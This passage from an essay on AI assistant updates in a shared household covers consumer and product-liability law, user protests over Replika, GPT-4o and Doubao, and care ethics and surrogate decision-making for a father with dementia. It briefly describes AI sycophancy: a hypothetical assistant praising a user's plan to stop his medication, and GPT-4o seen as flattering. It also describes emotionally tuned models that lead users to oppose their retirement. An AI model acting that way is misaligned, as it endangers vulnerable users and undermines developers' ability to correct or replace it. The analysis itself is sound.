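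The proposal also addresses features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions, mostly by requiring companies to provide an off switch. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them engaged. The Commission had considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Yet 58 per cent of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

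An off switch has a further problem in a shared home. The father may not know it exists, and if it is in the account settings, the daughter will decide for him and her son whether to use it.

The father might benefit from the rules on vulnerability, which would name disability, age and other circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that a person's situation can make him vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. It is doubtful, though, whether ordinary tiredness would be grave enough. These rules concern unfair commercial practices, which can affect people who have signed nothing, but they would not give the father notice of a new model or a right to keep the old one.

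### The people who have no contract

Article 19 protects "the consumer", meaning the person who has the contract with the trader. In the invented household, that is the daughter. The email about change B goes to her, and only she can end the contract. The developer doesn't have to tell her son or her father, even though her father relies on the assistant every morning. The carer wouldn't count as a consumer even if she had the contract, because she uses the assistant for her job and the directive defines a consumer as someone acting outside a trade or profession. If the daughter misses the email or forgets to mention it to the others, the developer has still complied with Article 19.

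Product design can narrow this gap. If a European assistant let each adult join with a separate account, as Google's CC does, everyone who accepted the terms might have their own contract, in exchange for personal data rather than money. The company would then owe each of them notice. The father could decide for himself to leave, if he understood the notice. His grandson would still have no contract if the assistant admitted only adults.

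General contract law sometimes helps people other than the buyer. The UK's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, for instance, lets a person who isn't a party to a contract enforce a term meant to benefit them, but companies can exclude this right in their standard terms and often do. A contract for "the family" might support such a claim in principle, but suing would be expensive for someone who only wants to know why the assistant has stopped talking about tablets.

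The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets any natural person harmed by a defective product claim compensation, whether or not they bought it. The directive treats software as a product, including cloud-based AI systems. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, some damage to property, and loss of private data. The father, the boy and the carer can therefore claim on the same footing as the daughter, and no term she accepted can remove their right to do so.

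It also covers changes made after the sale. Usually a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update necessary for safety. If the father had stopped taking his tablets because an updated assistant praised the idea, and had become ill, the developer could not avoid liability by proving that last month's version was safe. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove a defect, and the father had shown that one was likely, the court could presume it.

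The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. An assistant that went on sale before then may begin under the old rules and move to the new ones if a later update is a "substantial modification". Broadly, that means the update changes the product's original performance or purpose and adds a risk the manufacturer hadn't foreseen. A new model might qualify, but a small adjustment of tone probably wouldn't.

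Claims over bad advice face a separate difficulty, because the directive's recitals exclude information from the meaning of "product". In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it was injured. A developer could argue that a wrong dose from its assistant is also only incorrect information. The father's lawyer would answer that the software produced the dose for him in reply to his question, so the software itself was unsafe. The lawyer's argument seems better, but the directive's text doesn't settle the point.

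None of this would compensate the father for losing his morning routine, or the boy for losing the old jokes. The carer couldn't recover the wages from a shift she missed because her schedule wouldn't open, since she was not injured. Change B would be a difficult case even if the father fell ill, because an assistant that declines to discuss medicines is not obviously defective. He would have to show that people could reasonably expect more of it, or at least a warning before it stopped.

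The directive is also a reason not to give the purchaser a veto over safety updates. The manufacturer's liability for a missing update depends on whether it controls the update, and the recitals give the example of an owner who fails to install an update the manufacturer has supplied, which is outside the manufacturer's control. If the daughter used a veto to refuse the patch in change A, and a burglar then used the stolen calendar to find her father alone and injured him, her father might have no claim against the developer.

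## The case for the people who use it every day

Consumer law gives the father almost no say over change B, because his daughter bought the assistant. Yet he uses it every morning, and he has put effort into it that she hasn't. He knows how to phrase questions to get useful answers, and the assistant's memory holds his own names for his tablets. The new model may make much of that effort worthless.

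One argument for daily users is based on reliance. A developer offers an assistant that behaves in a certain way, encourages people to use it daily and profits when they do. They arrange part of their lives around that behaviour, which takes effort, and can't take the results to a competitor. The developer could foresee this. If it then changes the behaviour, the people who lose by the change have a claim against the developer, whether or not they paid.

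American contract law has a similar idea called promissory estoppel. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of that law, a court can enforce a promise if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, that person did, and injustice would otherwise result. That person need not have paid anything. But the doctrine requires a promise, and few developers promise that an assistant's manner will stay the same. A legal article, *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, finds that current law barely addresses AI companions as long as the seller discloses that they are artificial and they perform as advertised.

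A decision can also affect people badly without entitling them to a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the example of the conductor Arturo Toscanini, whose retirement might cost his orchestra's musicians their jobs. Hardly anyone would say the musicians should get a vote on whether he retires. The example is persuasive partly because a vote could force a man to go on working, which is a much worse imposition than making a company run an old model for three more months. Most people would probably also think Toscanini owed his players some warning. Users' reliance on an assistant therefore seems a good reason to give them notice, time and a hearing, but a more doubtful reason to give them a right to refuse changes.

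### Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025

People's reliance on an assistant deserves more weight if they lose more when it changes. Some of the best evidence of how much they lose comes from Replika, an app that its maker, Luka, markets as a caring companion.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that had joined in before now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or whether it would last. Some wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

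The same researchers surveyed active Replika users, who said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. The closeness survey had 101 participants, all volunteers from Replika forums, so its findings apply to committed users of an app built for intimacy. Most people would presumably miss a household assistant less.

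De Freitas and his colleagues have since added a general-purpose assistant to the comparison, in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to Replika and ChatGPT. They classified the posts by sentiment and emotion and compared the 30 days before an update with the 30 days after it. The Replika update removed erotic role-play, and the ChatGPT update was the August 2025 launch of GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering than GPT-4o.

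The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent in the Replika community and from 20 to 33 per cent in the ChatGPT one. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and people wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20 per cent of the Replika posts about this kind of loss, and 15 per cent of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, notes that the rise in negative Replika posts lasted nearly a month.

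These figures are shares of posts, so they can't show what share of users suffered. An unpopular update prompts people who rarely post to write, while those who like it or don't notice it have little reason to. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users choose to be there and are more likely to be heavy users, and that his team measured language and made no clinical assessments. He suspects that the reactions come partly from users' circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, and partly from how companies design the apps. The study gives good reason to believe that an update can hurt some people badly, including users of a product that nobody sells as a companion, but it doesn't estimate how many.

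On 24 March 2023, Luka partly reversed its change by letting users return to the earlier version of their companion, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. In effect, Luka based eligibility on whether people had relied on the old companions, since newer users had never known them and so had lost nothing.

De Freitas and colleagues also suggest that an improvement could do similar damage. One of their examples is a companion that gets better at dealing with several users, which weakens its connection with each of them. That could easily happen when a company turns a personal assistant into a household one.

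### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days, though only for paying users according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely successive GPT models handle emotional conversations. People who had relied on GPT-4o every day in the free version didn't get it back.

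*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI announced the retirement of the restored GPT-4o on 29 January 2026 and withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February, 641 days after its release.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts from the first wave of protest, between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as a creative business that had lost a working partner without notice. Only 6 per cent expressed both, which means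 that many of the people who relied on the model for practical reasons didn't describe it as a friend.

Lai then tested whether posts that complained about losing a choice were more likely to contain particular kinds of protest. A program searched each post for listed phrases and scored it from 0, for no mention of lost choice, to 3, for words such as "forced" or "imposed". It separately marked posts that demanded rights, consent or a say, and posts that expressed grief or betrayal. Demands for rights appeared in 27.7 per cent of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9 per cent of the rest. Such demands were about twice as common in posts that scored 2 or 3 as in the others. Grief was only slightly more common in those posts, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

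The result depends on very few posts. The 41 that scored 2 were no more likely to demand rights than posts with lower scores, so the difference at that threshold comes from the 31 that scored 3, about half of which demanded rights. The categories are also close in meaning, because someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is already close to talking about rights. All the posts came from 381 accounts on one platform, and Lai describes the findings as associations rather than proof of cause.

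Even so, Lai's distinction is useful because the two complaints call for different remedies. Someone who grieves for GPT-4o wants it back, while someone who objects to having no choice might have accepted its retirement if OpenAI had asked first or let them pick the date.

Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, an AI model, sorted the posts. In 46 per cent of the posts that made a specific demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted GPT-4o restored or kept. In about 12 per cent they asked for a fairer transition, with more notice or a better replacement, and in only 1 per cent they asked for compensation or a similar remedy. In half of the posts calling for more control over the choice of model, people appealed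 to users' rights, and in about a tenth they appealed to trust or a relationship. This fits Lai's finding. But Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human coder, and has not yet checked the coding of demands this way.

Some users try to repair the damage themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how people who treat ChatGPT as a companion write instructions to bring back its old behaviour after an update. It draws on interviews, a survey and Reddit discussions. Writing such instructions takes skill and persistence. The father in the invented household couldn't do it, and his daughter would need to know which parts of the old manner he missed to do it for him.

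### China's rules on humanlike AI and the July 2026 withdrawals

In China, a change in the law led companies to withdraw the companions from their assistants. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational services. They probably wouldn't cover an assistant that only keeps a calendar, but they might cover one that keeps a lonely person company.

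The Measures contain several rules that matter to users:

- Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services. Providers must identify minors and limit them to a special mode with time limits, and parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use and block particular characters.
- For older people, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings and respond promptly to requests for help.
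- Users of any age must have ways to copy and delete their chat history. A user who seems dependent must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
- A provider that ends a service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a prompt notice. Latham & Watkins mention no minimum period of notice and no duty to help users take a character elsewhere.

Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes the regulator's draft, open for comment from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, which would have barred services from simulating an older user's relatives. The final Measures keep that kind of ban only for minors, so an elderly widow may still talk to an imitation of her husband if a company offers one.

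Two of China's largest AI assistants, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, had let users create characters with a fixed personality and way of speaking. *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026) distinguishes these from agents that shop or make bookings, and says people used the characters for language learning and writing as well as role-play. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Doubao told users on 3 July that the feature would end on 15 July. Qwen announced a day later that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and the remaining agent functions by 15 July. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June.

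Doubao's users therefore had 12 days to prepare, and Qwen's had as few as six. Doubao let people view and export their characters' settings and conversations until 15 October, when it would delete both. Qwen said users would lose access to their agents' settings and past conversations. The right to copy one's chat history took effect only on 15 July, too late to help people whose agents Qwen had disabled on 10 July.

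Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a 24-year-old postgraduate, Li, who had talked for about two years to a Doubao character based on a video-game villain, at times for more than five hours a day. She credited the character with pulling her out of self-doubt. Li said she could understand the commercial and regulatory reasons for the shutdown, but objected to its bluntness, which she felt ignored users' rights and what they had invested. Another user, Chen, had modelled a character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She called her use an addiction and said it had made her cling to the past. After the shutdown, she moved her data to another app and paid for a new version on a third, but neither felt the same.

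ByteDance offered to move Doubao's characters to its companion app, Maoxiang. Users doubted that the characters would be the same after the move, because the two apps' servers aren't connected. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, explains that a chat log records what a character has said but not how it would answer next, which depends on the model, the memory system and the safety rules all still running. The father's morning routine is hard to export for the same reason.

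Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, examined 5,372 posts about the Doubao shutdown on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and followed 114 accounts that posted both before and after it. In the days before the shutdown, those accounts wrote 350 posts about saving records and 738 opposing the closure or asking ByteDance to keep the service, but only 27 about finding a replacement app. Accounts that wrote more about companionship or farewell beforehand tended to write more about saving records and rebuilding characters afterwards. Ling and Zou searched partly for words about saving and moving data, which probably inflated some of these counts, and they included reposts and news reports. What people discussed in their posts may also differ from what they did.

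It is less clear who made the decision. The state imposed the rules, but the ban on virtual partners covers only minors, and ByteDance still offers companion characters through Maoxiang. To keep the feature in Doubao, an app with 382 million monthly users by June, the company would have had to identify minors, run a separate mode for them, watch for users in crisis and file safety assessments. In its notice to users, the company cited "product function adjustments". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who said the companies might also want to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

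Replika's users had a similar experience when a regulator acted to protect minors and the company took something away from adults as well. Users find it hard to contest such a change because the company can refer them to the state, and the state can answer that it never asked for the shutdown. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that some Chinese users uninstalled the apps, while others urged people to call both the authorities and the companies. Users could comment on the draft regulations in January, but nobody could have known then that Doubao would respond by closing the feature.

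A developer can also run out of money. In October 2026 Character.AI, a companion service with about 12 million monthly users, filed for bankruptcy protection. It may close if it finds no buyer. Users could then export their data, but 爱范儿 notes that the company has not promised that their characters can move to another service. A right to export would still help users if a developer became insolvent, when a right to refuse changes would do little for them.

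### Homes where one person holds the controls

Most people in these studies had their own accounts, and the company made the changes. In a shared home, another member of the household may be the one who changes the assistant.

Household products usually build this inequality into their permissions. Members of a Google Home, for example, may have no access to the settings or activity records. Someone has to be able to remove a former flatmate, so some ranking makes sense. But the person who set up the speaker becomes the administrator by default, even if another member talks to it twenty times as often.

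Geeng and Roesner interviewed 18 people in shared smart homes for *Who's In Control?* (2019), before these devices could hold a conversation. Most of the participants had installed the devices themselves. The person who installed a device had an outsized role in choosing, controlling, monitoring and fixing it. The researchers heard few privacy complaints from others in the home, but suspected this was because they had mainly interviewed installers.

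People can't object to settings they don't know about, which adds to the inequality. In *Amazon vs. My Brother* (2020), Huang, Obada-Obieh and Beznosov interviewed 26 people who shared smart speakers and found that they often misunderstood what information the speaker made available to everyone in the house. Zeng and Roesner (2019) gave seven households an app with finer controls over who could do what and tested it for a month. People who trusted one another often saw little need for the restrictions. Most families may also get by on trust, but it is least useful in homes where somebody most needs protection.

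Visitors know even less about the devices around them. In *Privacy Perceptions and Designs of Bystanders in Smart Homes* (2019), Yao, Basdeo and colleagues asked 18 people to design protections for guests and others who don't control a device. Some designs had the guest and the owner negotiate. Others let guests protect themselves without asking the owner, which would suit someone who doesn't want to argue with a host.

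An employee who objects to a device in an employer's home risks the job as well as an argument. Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States for *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (2022). The workers' feelings about cameras often depended on how their employers used the footage and on their existing relationship. Their power to set conditions depended on how much they needed the job. A 2026 interview study of 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom found that AI features had increased monitoring in employers' homes, and that arrangements made through agencies left workers less able to negotiate. The workers had more control over devices in their own homes, though they were often unsure how long companies kept the data.

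Most of this research concerns cameras, locks, lights and simple speakers. The administrator of a current assistant controls more, and may be able to decide what it remembers about people and whether it reports their conversations. None of these studies measured what happens when an administrator changes the manner of an assistant that someone else relies on, so they are useful mainly for showing who holds power in the home and how rarely others challenge it.

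The reliance argument extends to the carer in the invented household, who didn't choose the assistant and uses it because the family expects her to. It would be unfair to tell her that she shouldn't have relied on it. If the daughter turns on reports of conversations, as in change C, the carer should at least know before her next shift. Her reliance doesn't entitle her to decide how the family runs its home, but she could reasonably ask for another way to leave notes, one that keeps her conversations with the father out of a report.

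### Harmful attachment, vetoes and users who disagree

A critic of the reliance argument can reply that some of this attachment exists because companies designed for it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials of AI that they had made seek relationships with its users by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. A developer can therefore turn relationship-seeking up or down, and one that profits from frequent use has a motive to turn it up. It would be perverse for a company to make people dependent and then cite their dependence as a reason to keep the product as it was.

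Some evidence suggests that such attachments can do harm. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared the Reddit posts of people who used companion chatbots with those of similar people who didn't, before and after the users began. In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, one of the researchers explains that users wrote more about relationships and expressed grief more openly, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. The researchers matched users statistically, but that can't rule out that people turned to a companion because their lives were already getting worse. In interviews, participants often said they had started when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup.

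When a product's design harms users, they have a weaker claim to keep it but a stronger claim to have it ended carefully. If a company encouraged Chen's attachment to an imitation of her former boyfriend, it is still responsible for her after switching the imitation off, and 12 days was a short time for her to prepare. De Freitas, who has documented the distress, told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) notes that no platform has yet deliberately designed how these relationships end.

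A veto is harder to defend. In Wu's study, about a fifth of the posts with specific demands were demands that OpenAI stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, a category that includes its safety mechanisms and the switching of emotional conversations to other models. Some of those changes may have been clumsy, but a right to refuse them would have the same drawback as a right to refuse the April 2025 rollback, which is that the people most harmed by the old behaviour might keep it longest. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats users' attachment to the model as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

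This objection has limits too, because if a developer can treat every protest as a symptom of dependence, users have no way to show that a change was a mistake. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Wu found that about 13 per cent of the posts with specific demands objected to portrayals of users as addicted or deluded, or to similar dismissals. Many of the complaints were about lost work, poor notice or a worse replacement, which a developer can check without deciding whether anyone's attachment was healthy.

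Users also disagree with one another. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to post under #Keep4o. In China, Ma and Zhang found that some Weibo users mourned long companionships while others saw the shutdown as sensible business and compliance with the law. A developer that listened only to protesters would hear from the users with the most to lose, who may deserve extra weight, but also from those with the most time and skill for campaigning.

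When every user has a separate account, a developer can settle some of these disagreements by offering more than one version for a while. This is harder with a kitchen speaker, because everyone in the room hears the same reply. If the four people in the invented household voted on change B, the father might well be outvoted, since each of the others has less to lose by it. The reliance argument depends on the father having organised his mornings around the old model when the others hadn't, and a vote would leave that out.

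## The case for adults who depend on care

The father's claim over change B has rested so far on the effort he put into the old model. As his dementia progresses, he will be less able to form a new routine or explain what he misses, so a claim based on effort would weaken as his need grew. Philosophers of care ethics, a field that began in the 1980s, start from a person's need instead of his effort.

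One of them is Eva Feder Kittay, whose adult daughter can't speak or read and needs help with everything she does. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011), Kittay argues that the independent adult assumed by most theories of justice is a fiction, because everyone depends on others for part of their life. She uses "care" to mean both the work of looking after someone and an attitude of concern, without which a carer won't find out what the other person needs. She thinks people do moral harm mostly by failing in responsibility or breaking connections that someone values, and less by violating rights. That describes the father's loss better than contract law does, because the developer ended something he relied on, and nobody checked how he would manage, but it broke no promise to him.

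Virginia Held, another founder of the field, treats care as both a practice and a standard for judging relationships. In *Values in Good Caring Relations*, Randall (2018) lists the seven qualities Held looks for: attentiveness, empathy, mutual concern, sensitivity, responsiveness, taking responsibility and trustworthiness. He argues that she overlooks competence and respect. A company can hardly feel empathy for the father, but it can be competent, respond to complaints and take responsibility for what an update does.

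The political theorist Joan Tronto offers the account that is easiest to apply to updates. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, divides care into four phases, which she worked out with Berenice Fisher:

- Caring about is noticing a need. In change B, somebody at the company would have to know that some users ask about their tablets every morning.
- Caring for is taking responsibility for meeting the need, including what those users will do after the update.
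- Care giving is the work itself, such as building a safer model or sitting down with the father to explain it.
- Care receiving is evaluating how well the care met the need.

In a 1993 passage that Bennett (2023) quotes in *Degrees of Care*, Tronto writes that the response of the person cared for is the only way to know whether care has worked. She adds that people who identify a need correctly can still cause new problems by the way they meet it. The developer in change B is right that a wrong dose could hurt the father, but its remedy leaves him with nobody to ask before the carer arrives. If Tronto is right, the change isn't finished when the developer ships the model, because someone still has to find out how the father is coping and deal with whatever has gone wrong.

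Customer ratings are a poor way to judge care. Tronto objects that they assume people are well informed and free to choose, which people in care often aren't. When the person can't respond, Tronto accepts the judgment of others in the same setting. The carer could therefore report on the father's behalf if the developer gave her a way to.

A company that sells a shared calendar can fairly answer that it sells software and never agreed to look after anyone. That answer is weak coming from a company that advertises reminders and conversation for older people. Kittay argues that society owes support to those who care for dependents, but placing that duty on a particular firm would take a further argument.

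### The disability-rights objection

Many disabled activists distrust the word "care". The sociologist Michael Oliver argued in 1989 that economic, political and social forces create disabled people's dependency. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, defined independence as making one's own decisions, even if one needs physical help to carry them out. Christine Kelly has studied a form of home care that grew out of this movement, in which disabled people receive cash to hire, train and manage their own workers. For the father, the nearest equivalent would be his own account and settings.

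The activists' worry applies to change C. The daughter has noticed a need, taken responsibility for it and done the work, so she can describe every report she receives as care and blame the dementia if her father objects. Tronto names paternalism, in which carers assume they know best, as a standing risk of care, and warns that institutions often treat suggestions from the people they look after as obstruction.

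Kittay replies that an ethics built on choice leaves out people like her daughter, and that it can reduce paid carers to instruments of someone else's independence. She has since tried to rule paternalism out of care altogether. In Marieke Potma's 2016 interview with her, *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, she says that an action isn't care until the other person takes it up as care. Parents often think their children will thank them later, but Kittay says that if the thanks never come, "maybe what you did wasn't care".

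Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, argues that this attempt to separate care from paternalism runs into many problems. One appears in change C, where the daughter has to guess whether her father will come to endorse the reports and can guess in her own favour. Bennett instead objects that people can receive care without recognising it, and proposes that care comes in degrees. The security patch in change A fits that view, since it protects the father even if he never hears of it.

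Morris (2001), in *Impairment and disability*, wants an ethics of care that promotes disabled people's human rights. A similar ethics seems right for a shared assistant. Care ethics explains why someone should check on the father after change B. He also needs a right to refuse, in case his daughter's attention turns into control.

### Four standards for deciding for someone else

On most days the father can say clearly what he wants, so nobody needs to decide for him. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, for example, presumes that an adult can decide, and an unwise choice doesn't prove that he lacks capacity. The Act requires capacity to be assessed separately for each decision when it arises, so he might be unable to manage the sale of his house and still be able to say who may hear his conversations.

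For the days when he can't decide, lawyers and ethicists have several standards:

- Known wishes: the surrogate follows what the person said or wrote while still able to decide. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people never write an advance directive, and that those who do often fail to foresee the situation that arises.
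- Substituted judgment: the surrogate tries to choose what the person would have chosen.
- Best interests: the surrogate picks the option that does most for the person's overall well-being.
- Supported decision-making: other people help the person understand the choice and express a view, and the decision remains his.

The legal basis for supported decision-making is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which gives disabled people the same legal capacity as others and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention told states to replace systems in which one person decides for another. It said that when serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, decisions should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, and that the best-interests standard should no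 longer apply to adults. Several governments disagree, including Canada and Australia, which have declared that they will continue to let one person decide for another in some cases. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

### How often surrogates are right

Substituted judgment works only if surrogates know what the person would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates predicted their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

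Later work on dementia found a similar average accuracy, with a wide spread. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 71 per cent, with about half the studies between 64 and 75. *Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (Dening and colleagues, 2016) reports much lower accuracy. Dening and colleagues interviewed 60 people in England with early dementia, all still able to consent to take part, and a relative or close friend of each. The relatives and friends averaged only 39 per cent, and 51 per cent even when the question concerned the person's current state of health.

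Researchers disagree about whether talking with the person helps. Clayton and colleagues identify five studies in which planning, or just listening to the person discuss their values, was associated with better predictions by surrogates. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites research suggesting that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. That could be bad if surrogates become more confident without becoming more accurate.

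These studies concern feeding tubes and resuscitation, but there is also some evidence against assuming that a daughter knows her father's daily routine better than his views on ventilators. *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* (2025) compared how people with dementia and their proxies rated the person's daily life. Family and other unpaid proxies gave exactly the same answer as the person about usual activities only 36 per cent of the time. The proxies weren't necessarily wrong, since people with dementia can misjudge how well they manage.

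One study of 228 pairs in Clayton and colleagues' review found that surrogates underestimated how much people with dementia cared about who helped them, not being a burden, and social activities. If the daughter makes the same mistake, she will undervalue an assistant that her father likes partly because it spares him from asking her for help.

Software might predict his wishes as well as she can. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose training a language model on a patient's own writings and records. They cite an early prototype, built with somewhat different methods, that reached 70.6 per cent accuracy, about the same as human surrogates. An assistant that has talked with the father for two years has plenty of such material. But using it would mean going through conversations he thought were private, which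 is what he may object to in change C.

Relatives don't always try to predict what the patient would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Most liked the idea of a predictor, but five would not have used one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made.

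### The father's case under each standard

In change B the developer has already decided to replace the model. The household can accept the new model, look for another assistant or, if the developer allows it, keep the old model for a while. Suppose the father asks every morning for the old model back, though before his illness he distrusted machines and rang the pharmacist about everything.

If he has capacity, his present wish settles what he wants, though it can't oblige the company to supply it. If he lacks capacity and left no instructions about assistants, substituted judgment favours the pharmacist. His best interests depend on facts the family probably doesn't have, such as how often the old model got doses wrong and how many tablets he would miss without it. Both risks are real for people like the 78-year-old in China described in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*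 (2026), who asks her assistant whether her blood-pressure medicine is safe with cold medicine and values it because it never loses patience when she forgets and asks again.

With supported decision-making, the carer might explain the change to him at the time of day when he thinks most clearly, let him try the new model, and offer him a labelled pill dispenser or a regular call from the pharmacy. He then chooses among these replacements. This takes time, so it works much better if the notice arrives before the update.

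Philosophers have long debated conflicts like the one between the father's past and present wishes. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin argued that the values a person held before dementia should take priority over what that person now enjoys. Rebecca Dresser replied that the person living now has interests of their own, which their earlier self may not have foreseen. Dworkin's view is more persuasive about refusing surgery than about a morning routine. If the old assistant comforts the father and its answers are safe, his former distrust of machines seems a poor reason to take it away.

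In change C, the father's refusal should be decisive whenever he understands what the reports are. On days when he doesn't, the answer depends on which standard is used. If he once told his daughter that what he says to the assistant is his own business, his known wishes rule out the reports. If he never mentioned it, but gave her access to his bank statements after a fraud, substituted judgment might allow alerts about suspicious callers but not reports about his worries. The best-interests standard gives her the strongest case for full reports, because a missed tablet or a stolen pension could lead to him losing his home, but that case is weaker if he realises she is listening and stops talking to the assistant.

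Support would probably lead to a narrower arrangement. He might agree to alerts when he misses a tablet or someone asks for his bank details, as long as the assistant tells him each time it sends one and he can have them stopped. The daughter can offer him this only if the developer has built it. If the product has a single switch for all reports, she has to choose all of them or none, and a worried relative will be tempted to switch it on.

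### Why a power of attorney may not help

A power of attorney may not settle who can change a shared assistant, though many families assume it does. *Surrogate Decision Making* traces the surrogate's authority to the common law of agency, under which one person acts for another. That authority extends only as far as the document and the law allow, and few powers of attorney mention an assistant.

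England has two kinds of lasting power of attorney. The one for property and financial affairs would let the daughter pay for her father's subscription. The one for health and welfare covers his daily routine and might cover the reports, but she could use it only when he lacks capacity to make the decision himself. American powers of attorney for health care usually concern treatment and often take effect only after a doctor finds that the patient can't decide.

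Most American states also have a digital assets law that lets an agent obtain the contents of a person's messages if the power of attorney expressly allows it. The law applies to the person's own accounts. The father has no account, so the agent cannot use the law to request his conversations, although the assistant may hold hundreds of them under his daughter's name.

In practice the daughter doesn't need a power of attorney to change the assistant, because she has the administrator password. A power of attorney would mainly add duties. Under English law, someone who holds one must act in the person's best interests and help them decide for themselves where possible, while an account holder can change the settings for any reason. The father could protect himself by stating in the document, while he is still able to, who may change the assistant and what it may report.

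### Studies of assistants and robots for older people

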